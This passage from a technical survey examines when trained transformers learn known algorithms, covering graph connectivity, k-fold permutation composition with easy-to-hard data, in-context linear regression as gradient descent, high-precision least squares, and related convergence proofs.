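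They also conclude that the network then has its full reach of 3ᴸ, but the lemma they cite only shows that 3ᴸ is an upper limit. For example, a network with every W at zero also has no heuristic part, yet it recognizes only direct neighbours. Gradient descent would leave that point, but the proof does not rule out other points where training could stop before the network has its full reach. The proof also leaves out the softmax, MLPs, normalization, small batches and Adam.

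### Training with and without graphs out of reach

The experiments cover some of these omissions. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer Disentangled Transformers from random, unconstrained weights on 4,096 random graphs with eight nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.2. W still came close to the form aI + bJ. They measured how much of W's squared size belonged to each part. When the training set included all graphs, the heuristic share rose at first and then fell. When it included only graphs of diameter 3 or less, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%.

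The diameter cutoff has to include the hardest graphs the network can handle and exclude those it can't. Ye and colleagues tested one-layer networks on graphs consisting of two separate chains, and varied the largest diameter allowed in training. Networks trained on diameters up to 2 could solve chains of length 2 but not chains of length 3. Networks trained on diameters up to 4 struggled with both. A limit of 3 worked best overall.

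A few training graphs beyond the networks' reach did little harm. The networks solved the two-chain graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic share stayed above roughly 90%. The first version of *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* reports that accuracy on individual pairs rose linearly with that share.

Ye and colleagues tested a standard transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer, vectors of 512 numbers, MLPs and layer normalization. They trained it on a billion random 20-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.08, showing it each graph once. They counted a graph as solved only if the network got every pair of nodes right. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs, but close to zero on graphs made of two ten-node chains or two ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Two layers can handle both kinds of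 graph, since neither has a diameter above nine.

When Ye and colleagues trained the same transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it generalized to both the chains and the cliques. The effect carried over to a network with most of the usual components, but this transformer used ReLU attention instead of softmax, so the result may not hold for softmax attention. They describe the transformer as learning the exact algorithm. For the standard transformer, the evidence is its accuracy on these unusual graphs and its near-symmetry under relabelling, which is weaker evidence than inspecting its weights would provide.

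Ye and colleagues report that adding layers did not help, which fits the theory poorly. A three-layer network has a reach of 27, more than any 20-node graph requires, so it should have learned the algorithm from unrestricted data. Their explanation is that training requires graphs at the limit of the network's reach, and 20-node graphs are too small for that with three layers. This explanation seems incomplete, because one-layer networks trained without such graphs still solved chains as long as the paths in their training data. Nine-step paths may be too rare in random graphs.

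A similar mismatch could have affected ALTA's 8-layer parity networks, since many of their training strings were too long for the sequential program to process in eight layers. One could train them on strings of at most eight bits and check whether they learn the sequential rule. The mismatch cannot explain why the network with 40 shared layers failed, or why BERT failed on SimpleLogic, because both had more layers than the known solution required.

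Other work finds that the training distribution determines what a transformer learns. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues report that small transformers can learn to search graphs when trained on the right distribution. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* studies a simpler mechanism, the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Training on varied contexts produced induction heads, while less varied data led to a shortcut based on position.

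### Compositions that need easier examples

In the connectivity task, every random graph contains some short paths, so the network always gets easy examples along with hard ones. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without easy examples.

Their task is *k-fold composition*. A permutation of N elements sends each element to a different one (or to itself). The input consists of k permutations σ₁, ..., σₖ and a starting element x. The network must also learn k hidden permutations π₁, ..., πₖ, which stay the same for all inputs, and compute

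f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ( ... σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) ... ))

Suppose N = 3, k = 2 and x = 1. If π₁ sends 1 to 2, σ₁ sends 2 to 1, π₂ leaves 1 unchanged and σ₂ sends 1 to 2, the answer is 2.

When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this exactly, so five layers are enough for k = 16. The first layer stores the hidden permutations in its attention weights and applies one πᵢ and σᵢ. Each later layer joins two stretches of equal length, which doubles the number of completed steps.

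Finding these weights from k-fold examples alone is very hard. Wang and colleagues prove this for *statistical query* learners, which never see individual examples and get only averages over the data, each with some error. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since a gradient is an average over examples. Such a learner needs either

N^Ω(k) queries, or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k)

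where Ω(k) stands for an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. By the usual rule that n examples give an accuracy of about 1/√n, either the running time or the number of examples grows exponentially with k. The data are not the problem, because roughly kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. The difficulty is that a partly correct solution is almost uncorrelated with the final answer, so the loss gives the learner no sign of progress.

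With easier examples, the exponential growth disappears. Wang and colleagues train in stages on 1-fold, 2-fold, 4-fold and longer compositions up to k, with one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the readout in each stage. They prove that this learns the task with a number of examples on the order of

k⁴N⁶

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, whereas it squares Nᵏ.

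The stages are unnecessary, because the same bound holds if the network trains on all the lengths at once. Until a layer has learned its step, it attends to all positions equally and passes on no useful signal, so the next layer has almost no gradient. The layers therefore learn one after another without a schedule. The shorter compositions act much like trace supervision, because the answer to a 2-fold problem is an intermediate value of a 4-fold one.

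In experiments with N = 5, a five-layer network learned 16-fold composition in stages, and a four-layer network learned 8-fold composition from mixed data. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with MLPs, layer normalization and Adam. It learned 4-fold composition from 100,000 examples of mixed 1-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold problems, but failed when trained only on 4-fold problems.

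The positive theorems assume a setup that makes training much easier. They fix the value matrices, which determine what each head copies, to match the known solution. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but their gradient is zero if they start at zero, so training would need some other way to find them. The theorems also assume that k is a power of two and that the network has a separate readout for each length, which ties every layer to its own subtask.

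*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that hardness proofs like this lower bound usually concern the worst function in a class and do not show that any particular function is hard. However, it cites recent proofs that gradient descent has difficulty with one specific function, parity over all input bits.

Hard examples affect training differently in the two tasks. Connected pairs that are too far apart for the network to handle strengthen the heuristic, so removing them helps. A five-layer network can solve the 16-fold problems, and they do no harm in a mixture, but on their own they provide too little signal for gradient descent to start learning.

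Evidence is mixed on whether the order of the examples also matters. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard ordering with random sampling when further training language models on deductive reasoning, and found no consistent advantage for ordering. This is compatible with the theorem about mixed data, since random sampling also includes easy problems. Order did matter in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), where small transformers had to learn several rules for generating sequences. When the rules were added one at a time, two-layer networks learned five and four-layer networks learned ten, including in cases where training on all the rules together had failed. The curriculum for ten-digit addition also changed over time, but its designer did not test a fixed mixture of the same examples, so it is unclear whether the order mattered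 there.

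## Linear regression in context, where trained weights match a construction

Ye and colleagues' connectivity networks came close to the known solution only after a change to the training data. On a simpler task, predicting the values of an unknown linear function, ordinary training produces weights that match a known construction. The task is a simplified version of *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights.

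*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the task of linear regression in context. Each prompt contains N example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x, where yᵢ = w · xᵢ for a hidden vector w, and the network has to predict w · x. Every prompt has a new random w, so memorizing past ones doesn't help. Least squares, the standard method, recovers w exactly when there are at least as many noiseless examples as dimensions.

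### One attention layer as one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023, first posted in 2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues set the weights of a single attention layer by hand so that it takes one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Unlike the gradient descent that trains the network, this step leaves the layer's weights unchanged. It adjusts an estimate v of the hidden vector, starting afresh for every prompt.

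The estimate's squared error on the examples is

L(v) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (v · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of size η from v = 0 gives v = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query is

v · x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

*Linear attention*, which is attention without the softmax, computes a sum of this form. For each example, it multiplies the value by the dot product of key and query, then adds up the results. Each example is one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), the query is the token (x, 0), and the weights are

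```
key matrix = query matrix = [ I  0 ]     value matrix = [ 0   0 ]     projection = (η/N) * I
                            [ 0  0 ]                    [ 0  -1 ]
```

The key and query matrices keep x and drop y, and the value matrix keeps −y. The last entry of the query token then holds the negative of the prediction, and the readout flips the sign.

Take a prompt with the one-dimensional examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 1/2.

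| Example | Key | Value | Key × query | Value × key × query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by η/N = 1/4 and flipping the sign gives 7.5. Explicit gradient descent gives the same result. The slope at v = 0 is −(1·2 + 2·4)/2 = −5, so the step leads to v = 2.5, and 2.5 × 3 = 7.5.

The right answer is 6, because w is 2. If the second example is (0.5, 1) instead, the same weights predict 1.875. The layer has one fixed step size, which cannot suit every prompt, so this construction is only approximately right, unlike the known solutions to parity or addition. In von Oswald and colleagues' main experiments, with ten examples in ten dimensions, the squared error with the best step size is still about half that of always answering 0.

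### Comparing the trained layer with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer from small random weights with Adam, using new prompts at every step. They gave the constructed layer the best step size they could find, then compared the two layers' predictions and *sensitivities* on 10,000 new tasks. The sensitivities are how the prediction changes with each coordinate of the query. Because both layers' predictions are linear in the query, each layer's sensitivities are its implicit estimate of w.

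Within 5,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the two layers' sensitivities rose almost to 1, and the differences in their predictions and sensitivities fell almost to 0. The layers also had the same loss, which rose in the same way when the inputs or hidden vectors were larger than in training. When von Oswald and colleagues applied each layer 50 times in a row, scaling every update to 75% of its size, both losses kept falling along the same curve.

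Matching behaviour doesn't prove that the weights match, so the weights were compared too. Multiplying the combined key-query matrix by a number and dividing the combined value-projection matrix by the same number leaves the output unchanged. After correction for this scaling, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as both. Few results in this field come so close to showing that training ended at the known weights.

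The match depends on the number of training prompts. Layers trained on a fixed set of 128 prompts did not agree with the construction, while layers trained on several thousand agreed almost perfectly. In some runs, the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. This delay probably occurs because the output depends on a product of two matrices that both start near zero, so neither gets much gradient until the other has grown. Adding a second attention head removed the delay.

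*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task learn the same one-step algorithm, so the result is not specific to attention. The paper also reports that the learned form is more compact than its own construction.

### Several layers and a better algorithm

Stacking the constructed layer K times gives K steps of gradient descent, but trained networks with K layers did better than that. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain the difference with a small addition to the algorithm. In each layer, the trained networks also transform the inputs:

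xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

Here X has the example inputs as its columns, and γ is a small number. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined method GD++.

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because the step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction. The transformation reduces these differences. Each eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ measures the variation along one direction, and the transformation changes it to λ(1 − γλ)². For prompts with 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7, and the trained networks had a γ of about 0.099. With these values, the transformation hardly changes the smallest eigenvalue and leaves none above 1.5, so the ratio of largest to smallest falls from about 80 to 16.

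A two-layer network with shared weights matched GD++ almost perfectly with a single η and a single γ, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones still worked. The predictions of a five-layer network with separate weights also matched, with a separate η and γ for each layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss for most random seeds, possibly because a change of scale in one layer can offset a change in another, so correcting a single scale per layer is no longer enough.

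Training did not find the first multi-layer construction because a better solution existed nearby, and von Oswald and colleagues could then write down weights for that solution.

### Proofs that training arrives

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that if the inputs are standard normal, every global minimum of the training loss for one linear attention layer implements the construction, a single gradient step on linear regression. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer also multiplies the step by a matrix that compensates for this, which is called *preconditioning*. Even when a random neural network generates the answers, the best layer still takes a plain gradient step on linear regression.

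A global minimum is no use if training gets stuck elsewhere. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does not, under these assumptions:

- The layer has linear attention, with the key and query matrices merged into one and the value and projection matrices merged into another.
- The inputs are normal with a fixed covariance Λ, and the answers have no noise.
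- Training follows the exact average loss over infinitely many prompts in infinitely small steps.
- The weights start small, and those that the solution does not use start at zero.

Training then converges to a layer that predicts

x · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

where N is the number of examples in the training prompts, M is the number in the test prompt, and tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. For standard normal inputs in d dimensions, Γ⁻¹ amounts to a step size of 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N). With one dimension and two examples, this is the 1/2 of the worked example.

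The formula also implies that the trained layer fails on prompts much longer than those in training. Training on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions gives a step size of 1/2.1, or about 0.48, which suits only prompts of that length. As the number of examples in a prompt grows, the sum approaches w and the prediction approaches about 0.48 w · x, less than half the right answer. This failure of length generalization occurs at the global minimum, so a better optimizer would not help.

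Changing the scale of the inputs causes similar errors. Doubling every input makes the prediction about four times the right answer, even for a model trained on long prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that varying the covariance across training prompts does not solve the problem for a single linear layer, although larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in their experiments.

For several layers with shared weights, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* proves that the global minimum implements several steps of preconditioned gradient descent and that training converges to it quickly. The proof again assumes linear attention. Less is known about layers with separate weights. Mahankali and colleagues describe a concurrent result that weights implementing k such steps can have a gradient arbitrarily close to zero, but these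 weights need not be a minimum.

### How precisely networks learn least squares

Numerical software solves least-squares problems almost to the precision of the computer's numbers. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, asked whether trained networks can do the same. They used problems with 20 equations, five unknowns and no noise. With 32-bit numbers, the lowest mean squared error one can expect is about 10⁻¹⁴.

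Standard transformers stalled at an error of about 10⁻⁸, and going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. When the targets were ten times larger than in training, the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸, although the larger numbers alone would account for only a factor of 100. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept roughly the same precision at both scales.

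The architecture is one cause of the shortfall in precision. Liu and colleagues broke gradient descent down into copying between positions, applying linear maps and multiplying numbers. Two-layer transformers learned the first two operations to an error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. Liu and colleagues also prove that a single softmax attention head cannot multiply exactly for all inputs. A deeper network could still approximate multiplication well, so the proof does not explain the whole shortfall.

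They therefore turned to linear attention and BaseConv, two architectures built only from additions and multiplications. BaseConv multiplies two transformed copies of the sequence entry by entry. With hand-set weights, it ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. When trained in the ordinary way on whole problems, it was no better than a transformer, so the optimizer is the most likely cause of the remaining error.

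Liu and colleagues simplified the task to study the optimizer. They gave the network a problem and a current estimate of its solution, and trained it to output the gradient at that estimate. This amounts to supervising one step of the algorithm, as in ALTA's trace experiments. Progress still stopped early because the training gradients were dominated by noise and pointed in nearly unrelated directions from one random batch to another.

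Two changes to training helped. The first adjusts the learning rate according to how well the batch gradients agree. It gradually lowers the rate while they agree and raises it when they stop, so the weights can leave the region where they are stuck. The second averages Adam's updates over time, which lowered the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

| Network | What it had to compute | Mean squared error |
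|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, ordinary training | Whole solution | 10⁻⁸ |
| BaseConv, ordinary training | Whole solution | 10⁻⁵ |
| BaseConv, hand-set weights | Whole solution | 10⁻¹³ |
| BaseConv or linear attention, new training method | One gradient | 10⁻¹³ |
| The same networks, applied repeatedly | Whole solution | 10⁻¹² |
| New training method | Four steps at once | 10⁻¹⁰ |

One cannot attribute part of the gap to the architecture and the rest to the optimizer, because either obstacle alone is enough to spoil the result. Changing only the architecture did not improve results on whole problems. On the single-gradient task, including MLPs and layer normalization could make the error up to a million times larger.

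The new method also did not close the gap for end-to-end training, because it needs the correct gradient as a target and an ordinary program to apply the trained network repeatedly. Precision on familiar problems did not guarantee that a network had learned a general algorithm. On targets outside the training distribution, BaseConv's error grew 10,000 times less than the transformer's, but the linear attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged.

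### Recovering a class of teachers

A proof from March 2026 covers softmax attention and a wider range of functions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, consider a teacher of the form

f(X) = σ(V X S)

The matrix X has one column for each of D positions. For each output, S averages K of these columns, V applies a linear map to the average, and σ is a ReLU, a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero) or the identity. Which columns S averages depends on the output's position, not on the input's content.

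This class includes a convolution layer with average pooling, a graph convolution in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and the average of a few fixed tokens. The RASP program for reversing strings of a fixed length is also in this class, with K = 1 and V equal to the identity. Counting how often each letter occurs is not in the class, because its attention pattern depends on the letters.

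The student is a one-layer transformer that computes its attention scores from position codes alone. The theorem assumes standard normal inputs, the exact average loss, mutually orthogonal position codes, a small step size η and a D that is large compared with K and the number of output rows. All weights start at zero. After enough steps, the student's loss exceeds the teacher's by an amount between two constant multiples of

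K D⁴ / (ηT)

where T is the number of training steps. The student's value matrix and attention shares both converge to the teacher's.

At a rate of 1/T, halving the excess loss takes twice as many steps, so going from an error of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ would take a million times as many. The rate is slow because the softmax puts zero attention on the wrong positions only if the scores become infinite, and during training the scores grow only like log T. Unlike the sample-complexity bounds for C-RASP teachers, which assume a learner that draws weights at random, the theorem covers gradient descent, but it assumes unlimited data.

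Restricting attention to position codes is less artificial than it sounds, because when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a layer on such a teacher without the restriction, the weights outside the restricted model hardly changed. In another experiment, the teacher was the first layer of a network trained on images of handwritten digits. The student's value matrix reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's, and its attention matched except at patches on the edges of the image. Those patches are nearly always blank, so attending to them barely affects the output and the data do not determine the right pattern there.

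### Softmax attention and language models

The networks in these proofs have a single layer, sometimes applied repeatedly, and their outputs are linear or nearly linear in each weight matrix. A small error in a weight therefore causes a small error in the prediction, so the gradient of the loss remains useful for training. In Chiang and Cholak's parity network, by contrast, a 2% error in one weight can reverse the answer.

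Softmax attention only partly preserves this property. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step. For small scores s, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, and the constant 1 adds an unwanted average over all examples. With two heads, the trained network subtracted one head's output from the other's, which cancelled most of this term and brought the network much closer to a gradient step. Layer normalization also weakened the match.

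The problem fades as prompts get longer, at least for Gaussian inputs. Multiplying a Gaussian density by an exponential only shifts its centre, by an amount proportional to the query, so softmax attention over infinitely many Gaussian tokens is exactly linear. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses this to extend the convergence result of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett to a softmax layer with long enough prompts. The theorem doesn't say how long the prompts must be, and in the paper's experiments linear attention did better at every length, though the gap shrank as prompts grew.

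Other proofs for softmax attention relax one restriction and keep others. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, prove convergence for any number of layers trained together, but they use a specially designed optimizer and the model has only a single fixed linear map to learn. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains one softmax layer to imitate a gradient step for classification, and proves that the loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. Softmax can also change which algorithm the model learns. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), also on classification, linear attention learns a plain gradient step, while softmax attention learns one that compares examples by a similarity measure and adapts its step size to the prompt.

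The construction needs each input and its answer in the same token, but language models receive them as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network learned to copy each answer next to its input in the first layer and to take one gradient step in the second. Training took about ten times as long, and it worked only with softmax in the first layer.

Language models train on ordinary text, not on regression prompts. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that GPT models nevertheless learn from their prompts by an implicit form of gradient descent, because the effects resembled those of fine-tuning on the same examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that examples in the prompt changed the output probabilities of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter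 language model, differently than gradient descent on the same examples did. They also found that the hand-set weights in earlier papers had properties unlike those of real language models. Since they applied gradient descent to the language model itself, their results do not rule out that the model fits some smaller internal model by gradient steps, as the regression networks do.
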